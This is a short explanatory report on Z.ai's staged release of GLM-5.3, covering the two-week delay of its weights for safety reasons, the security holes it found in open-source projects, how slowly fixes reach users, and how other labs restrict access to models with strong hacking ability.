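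Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026, delaying the weights by two weeks. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that to his knowledge no Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before. Concordia AI later wrote the risk framework with Z.ai. Z.ai also published a record of 2,436 security holes in 269 open-source projects, including Apache projects.

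Two weeks is enough time to find many security holes but probably not to close them. Ollama took longer than that to fix a single memory leak, and its users were slow to install earlier fixes. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models and have no fixed end date for their restrictions. A maker that intends to publish its weights could instead wait until the most important fixes had reached most users, though a competitor might release a similar model in the meantime.

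Thinking Machines says that a model should move to the next stage only when the evidence supports it, and that a release does not have to end with open weights. But it has not yet decided what evidence would be enough or how to measure whether defenders are ready.
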